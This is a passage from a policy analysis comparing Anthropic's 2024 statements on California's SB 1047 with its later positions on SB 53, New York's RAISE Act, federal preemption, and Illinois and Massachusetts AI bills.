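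Alexander attributes the veto to favours Newsom owed opponents of the bill. He names the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, and concentrates on Conway, who gave $200,000 to fight the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom and helped organise the technology industry against it. Much of Alexander's account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, and a 2021 donation does not show why Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, also blamed the technology industry's money and influence, but named no one.

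Wiener and the three sponsors' representatives did not mention Anthropic in their statements on the veto. This is only weak evidence that they thought it blameless, because they had reason to avoid criticising a company whose help they might want the following year. Alexander did not blame Anthropic either. He wrote that it had "dithered" over an earlier version and then come out in support, which is a more generous description than the text of Amodei's letter supports.

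Wiener also said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". If the governor's office was not telling the bill's own author what it would accept, Anthropic could not easily have known which version was viable. Anthropic might have had better private information than Wiener, but nobody has shown that it did.

The critic who wrote the November 2025 case against Anthropic had conceded that Amodei's letter undercut predictions that the bill would ruin the industry, and the veto message is consistent with this. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he did not predict that companies would flee or stop releasing models, as the industry had in its letters. He may have preferred to justify the veto on safety grounds, or he may have found Amodei more convincing than the Chamber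 on that question but vetoed the bill anyway.

### What an earlier or clearer endorsement might have done

Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill in some ways. If the July text would have done more good than harm, the amendments were worth making only if they made the bill sufficiently more likely to become law. Suppose the August text was worth a fraction *w* of the July text, and that the July text had a chance *p* of becoming law and the August text a chance *q*. The amendments were a good trade if *wq* was greater than *p*. If *w* was 60 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, and *q* was the 40 per cent that forecasters gave, the trade was good only if *p* was below 24 per cent. If the July text would have done more harm than good, the amendments were worth making at any odds, as long as they made the bill beneficial.

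Whether the amendments improved the bill's chances depends largely on why Newsom vetoed it. If he meant what he wrote, the strength of the fines was not his concern, and cutting them did little to help the bill. In that case *q* was about equal to *p*, and anyone who preferred the July text should regard the amendments as a loss. If he really vetoed the bill because companies and investors disliked it, softening it was a sensible strategy, but the amendments did not go far enough, and perhaps no version that did would have been worth passing.

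The critics face a similar difficulty. An early endorsement from Anthropic would have added to those of Musk, Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Alexander reports that Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed it anyway, so one more endorsement might not have changed anything.

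But unlike most of these names, Anthropic was a leading frontier developer that the bill would have regulated. Newsom began his message by boasting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If he feared being blamed for harming that industry, he might have taken an unqualified endorsement from one of its best-known members seriously. Musk offered something close to this, but he was feuding with his rival OpenAI and was a prominent critic of California's Democrats, so his support would not have reassured Newsom in the same way.

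The critics' case is weaker for July than for August. In July, endorsing the existing text would have meant giving up changes that Anthropic thought would improve the law, and Dempsey objected to the text mainly on its merits. By 22 August the Assembly had made its last changes. Newsom could then only sign or veto the bill, so Anthropic could have supported it more strongly without losing any influence over the wording. The defence that Anthropic was trying to make the bill viable explains its July letter, but not why it didn't ask Newsom to sign a bill that it thought would probably do more good than harm. Amodei's doubts about the auditors and the injunctions explain that better, and so might the commercial pressures that critics suspected.

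Nobody can say how much a stronger letter would have helped without knowing how close Newsom was to signing.

More evidence could reduce the uncertainty. The advice Newsom received from his staff would show whether they treated Anthropic's letter as support, and whether they thought a clearer letter would protect him politically. His advisers could say whether he had already decided by late August. Wicks could say whether she would have released the bill without the amendments, and Wiener's staff could say which amendments they adopted mainly to satisfy Anthropic and which mainly to satisfy the governor. Confirming the charge that Anthropic's early opposition discouraged some of the bill's natural allies would require those organisations to say so publicly.

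The employee's account of a strong bill that could not become law dates from after the veto, when the outcome was known. A July 2024 memo in which Anthropic's policy staff estimated the bill's chances, with and without their changes, would be much better evidence of what they believed when they wrote to Wicks. Anthropic could settle part of the argument by releasing such a memo, if one exists.

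## Whether Anthropic's later record matches the reasons it gave in 2024

Three views in Amodei's August 2024 letter to Newsom can now be checked against Anthropic's later actions. He wrote that transparency without harder incentives would be too weak, that Congress would probably act too late, and that prescriptive rules might suit the industry in as little as two to three years. The two-year mark was 21 August 2026.

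If those were Anthropic's real reasons, it should have pushed for more than disclosure, backed state laws while Congress stalled, and become more willing to accept binding rules as the industry matured. Its record since then fits the second expectation well and the other two less well.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around their recommendations.

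The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the version of SB 53 described in a September 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, August text | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | An SSP, plus a duty to take reasonable care | A published "frontier AI framework", with no standard for how good it must be |
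| Dangerous models | Bans release, and most other uses, if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Fines | Up to 10 per cent of computing costs, or 30 per cent for repeat violations, but only after harm or with an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
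| Liability after a catastrophe | Courts consider the quality of the SSP | No such clause |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Cloud customer checks | Yes | No |
| Companies covered | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
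| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 was stricter than SB 1047 in one way, because the state could fine a company for failing to publish a framework, report an incident or follow its own plan, even if no harm had followed. Dempsey had asked for much the same in July 2024.

But he had paired it with liability after a catastrophe, which SB 53 left out. A company with a weak plan could therefore publish it, follow it and satisfy the law. SB 53 listed subjects the plan had to cover, including cybersecurity and how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, but it did not require the plan to address them well.

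The bill had been stronger two months earlier, in July. According to an analysis from the same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the committee's members were then adding yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The Attorney General would also have been able to update the definition of a large developer.

Amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed both provisions and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The bill no longer protected contractors, such as outside testers, who warned the state about a model. Companies would now give summaries of their risk assessments for models used only internally to the state in confidence, rather than to the public.

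Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. According to KQED (2025), it was the first large AI company to do so. The trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 still wanted changes, including TechNet, to which Anthropic had belonged in 2024, so the endorsement was of some use to Wiener. He said that it could be hard to tell where AI companies would come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic", although Anthropic had expressed uncertainty about SB 1047 in August 2024.

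Anthropic suggested strengthening SB 53 by requiring companies to give more detail about their tests and by letting regulators update the rules. It also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Its support for updating the rules was a change from July 2024, when it wanted the state to be able only to raise the thresholds. Its suggestions did not include audits or liability, which is the clearest mismatch with the August 2024 letter. Amodei had warned Newsom about a law that relied on transparency without harder incentives, and a year later his company endorsed one with a $1 million fine.

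### Whether SB 1047 was "prescriptive"

Anthropic said SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in relying on disclosure rules instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Amodei told KQED he had seen a good idea at the heart of SB 1047 but feared "all these precise tests" would be too rigid and soon go out of date.

SB 1047 did not set precise tests, because companies would have chosen their own. The word "prescriptive" fits the July text a little better, since that version included official guidance and jury instructions. By the time Newsom vetoed the bill, it no longer included the Frontier Model Division, and Amodei had told the governor that his worries about hindering innovation in a fast-moving field were "greatly reduced".

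The August text of SB 1047 was still more demanding than SB 53, but that did not make it prescriptive. Calling it prescriptive may also have been useful to Anthropic in 2025, because SB 53 needed Newsom's signature and the description supported his decision to veto the earlier bill. This motive is a guess, and it is easier to establish that the description was inaccurate.

Amodei gave a better version of the argument in June 2026, in a note to his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own RSP, he wrote that if the company fixed a list of safety requirements in advance, ones that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. This is a serious argument against writing the contents of an SSP into law, but SB 1047 did not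 do that.

### The RAISE Act and the argument with Alex Bores

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It gave them 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

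Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, publicly criticised the bill, suggesting that companies could face multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical breaches and that this put smaller companies at risk. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill, replied that lobbyists were already portraying it as a burden on start-ups and that Clark was repeating a falsehood. He pointed out that the bill would cover only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that banks and insurers already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that the first report could be short.

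Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. In July 2024, Dempsey had called work like the RSP a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model, and the New York bill used the same figure. Clark was right about the fines the text allowed, though Bores was right about what courts normally do. Clark's complaint about the fines resembled one the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made about SB 53 in September 2025, when they called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". Anthropic supported SB 53 anyway, so the size of the fine may have mattered more to it than the principle.

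New York enacted the RAISE Act after months of negotiation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the legislature originally included outside audits, which "heavy industry influence" helped remove. It does not name the companies that asked for the cut.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei counted RAISE among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. This is consistent with Clark's criticism if Anthropic objected to the bill's first version and backed the weaker one, roughly as it did with SB 1047. Without a record of what its lobbyists asked for in New York, outsiders can't tell how much credit the company deserves for the law, or how much blame for the missing audits.

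### Federal preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

Amodei was open to federal preemption. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarises a June 2025 article in which he proposed that states pass narrow disclosure laws that would give way once Congress set a national standard. That October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) repeated that he preferred a single federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He had taken the same position in his letter to Newsom, and events have since supported it. By August 2026 Congress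 had still not passed a law on frontier AI, and Fortune (2026) was publishing an appeal for it to act before the dispute over preemption caused the whole effort to fail.

The position also drew political attacks. A week before Amodei's October statement, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Pietsch (2025) quoted both remarks in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still attacking Amodei in August 2026, this time for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans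 queue for driving licences.

In November 2025, the critic made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic had privately argued for federal preemption and against parts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Both claims rest on unnamed sources. The first would be damaging only if Anthropic had wanted preemption without strong federal rules, because Amodei had already said publicly that a national standard should override state ones. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the European code. This shows that it could accept the final version, but it doesn't show what the company had asked for during drafting, since companies often bargain over a text and then sign it.

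Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for federal AI regulation eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint proposed evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, found that its most important requirements relied on methods that "do not yet exist", while its plan for preempting state laws was much more detailed. If Congress had enacted the blueprint as written, it could have overridden state laws before anyone had worked out how to run the federal system.

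On 4 June, between the two publications, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FGS Global (2026), it would preempt state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but judged that the preemption made it harmful overall.

Anthropic's plan, the Advanced AI Framework, set a much stricter condition (Anthropic (2026)). Under the plan, Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and only on the specific functions the federal law covered, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the plan as a response to Trump,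 who had urged Congress to supersede state rules.

If Congress rejects Anthropic's conditions for overriding state laws, those laws survive and bind Anthropic. A company that secretly wanted no rules would have been better off with the moratorium. This is true even if Anthropic knew Congress would reject its conditions, as a cynic could say. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

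### Illinois and Massachusetts

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have given it legal protection if its models contributed to large-scale harm. Anthropic lobbied against it, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, which drew on reporting by Wired. Anthropic's opposition closely matches the July 2024 letter, since liability after a catastrophe was the core of Dempsey's alternative to SB 1047.

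Anthropic and OpenAI then both supported Illinois's SB 315, which combined disclosure rules like California's with yearly outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that both companies backed the bill as it went through the legislature, while TechNet complained that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Amodei had raised a similar objection to SB 1047's auditors.

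Anthropic seems to have been satisfied because auditors in Illinois would check whether a company follows its own published framework, not whether it meets a vague duty like SB 1047's reasonable care. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* also reports that amendments answered concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should include, and how to protect proprietary information.

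Such an audit would do little about a plan like the two-page SSP, which is easy to follow because it promises so little. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, published by Transformer, calls SB 315 meaningfully stronger than earlier laws but not particularly burdensome, and takes the two companies' endorsements as a sign that they expected little trouble complying.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed again over a Massachusetts proposal, part of a larger economic development bill, that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic and safety groups supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that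 OpenAI wrote to the legislators on 18 and 19 August asking them to follow Illinois's approach. In early September, a conference committee had not yet made a decision.

The reviews differ in substance as well as frequency. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what it said, while a Massachusetts evaluator would examine the model itself. Of the state proposals Anthropic has supported, the Massachusetts one comes closest to the outside judgement before any harm occurs that the company resisted in 2024.

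Terms.Law (2026) calls one approach a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last, and the other "reverse federalism", a phrase OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, uses for getting the states to settle on one standard themselves. OpenAI's position has also changed a lot. In August 2024 Kwon argued that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government, but two years later the company was recommending Illinois's law to another state. This still fits his worry about a patchwork, because states that copied Illinois would have the same rules. In September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules. That fits Kwon's preference for federal action but goes much further than the three bills he had named.

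The table sets out the measures on which the two can be compared.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought major amendments, then judged the benefits likely to exceed the costs | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it after the September cuts | On neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026: legal protection for developers | Lobbied against it | Backed it |
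| SB 315, Illinois, 2026: yearly audits | Supported, after amendments | Supported |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026: evaluations every four months | Supports | Opposes, and prefers the Illinois law |
| Federal preemption | Only for a federal law as strong as its own framework, and only on the subjects that law covers | Central to its June 2026 blueprint |
| Mandatory national rules | Wants the government to be able to block dangerous models | Called for mandatory rules in September 2026 |

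OpenAI may have had some influence on SB 53 without taking a public side. KQED's article linked to a Politico report on the September cuts whose headline mentioned "apparent input from OpenAI, others". That is thin evidence, and the "others" could have included Anthropic.

### The 2026 framework against the 2024 requests

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework came out ten weeks before the two-year mark in Amodei's letter to Newsom. Several of its proposals reverse requests that Dempsey made to Wicks in July 2024.

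| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before harm | Only over a missing, unpublished or ignored SSP, false statements, or an imminent catastrophic risk | The government can block or deter a model if outside evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Judging a company's safety work | The company decides, and a court may review it after a catastrophe | Independent evaluators publish their own assessment |
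| Government agency | Abolish the FMD | An agency enforces the rules, updates the scope and ideally learns to evaluate models itself |
| Whistleblowers | Protect only reports of false statements or breaches of the SSP, and drop the rules for contractors | Protect reports of serious public safety risks, and include contractors |
| Fines | Same scale as the bill, on narrower grounds | Scale with global revenue and rise with repeat violations |
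| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, which the state could only raise | 10^25 operations, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 15 days |

The incident deadline is the one item that did not move at all.

Amodei's essay, published the same day, compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. In 2024 he had used aerospace as an example of a mature industry, so by that reasoning AI should mature before it gets a similar regulator. But Anthropic's framework calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young" and says that a mature independent evaluation ecosystem "does not yet exist".

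There has been some progress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, across American states and abroad, that companies should write and publish safety frameworks. Dempsey and SB 1047's sponsors already agreed on this in July 2024. Dempsey called the ways of telling a good plan from a bad one immature, and in June 2026 the researchers who criticised OpenAI's blueprint still described them as unfinished.

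Amodei had expected to accept stricter rules once the standards matured, but he asked for them because the danger had grown. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, pointing to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares the essay's title, transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

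This contradicts his 2024 position less than it seems to. He had described a dilemma between urgent risks and immature methods, and if the risks grow while the methods stay poor, a reasonable person might accept clumsier rules. The framework also still reflects his distrust of officials. Two of its suggested safeguards would require the agency to sue in court and let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, rather than on its own opinion of a model's risk.

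By late June, according to FGS Global, Anthropic's newest models were offline after the government cited a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then began working on a common method for judging jailbreaks.

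Anthropic's objection can be read as inconsistent, since it had just asked for the government to be able to block models and then objected when its own were affected. It can also be read as consistent, since Anthropic had asked for decisions based on independent evaluation, with protection against arbitrary ones, and nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify government action. Dempsey had predicted this sort of dispute if officials enforced standards before anyone had settled them.

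### Which explanation fits best

The hardest explanation to defend is that Anthropic has steadily resisted binding rules. That would fit the July 2024 letter, Clark's attack on the RAISE Act and the company's endorsement of SB 53 only after the legislature had removed the audits. It doesn't fit Anthropic's actions in 2026, when it fought a liability shield that would presumably have protected it too, and supported evaluations in Massachusetts that two of its largest rivals opposed. Publishing a framework takes a company little effort, but a bill it lobbies for might become law and bind it. Critics who still hold this view have to assume that Anthropic lobbied very differently in private than in public, and their only evidence for that comes from unnamed sources.

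A consistent belief that standards are immature explains the kind of law Anthropic has supported. From 2024 to 2026, it preferred that companies write their own plans and outsiders check them, without officials writing the tests. The belief does not explain the timing well, because Anthropic called for binding rules before mature standards existed. SB 53 also had no liability clause, although Dempsey had offered liability as the way to manage without such standards.

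The explanation that Anthropic adjusted its positions to what could pass fits more of the record, and Amodei partly confirms it. In the 2026 essay he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". A few paragraphs later he called transparency "the right approach at that time", because nobody knew what shape the risks would take. His letter to Newsom had warned that transparency alone was too weak, which agrees with the first remark but not the second.

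Politics can explain why Anthropic endorsed a bill without audits in 2025 and wanted more in 2026, when policymakers had become, as he put it, "unusually open". But it cannot be the only explanation, because in June 2026 the company asked for more than Washington was willing to consider.

Anthropic appears to have kept a fairly stable preference about who should write the tests, while varying how much enforcement it asks for according to what it thought legislators would accept and how visible the danger was. That is a respectable way to lobby, but it is hard to square with the forecast in the August 2024 letter. Amodei expected serious misuse in perhaps one to three years, and laws take time to write and longer to take effect. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and California requires none. By June 2026 Amodei was worried that even the new interest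 in regulation was "at least a year out of step" with the technology.
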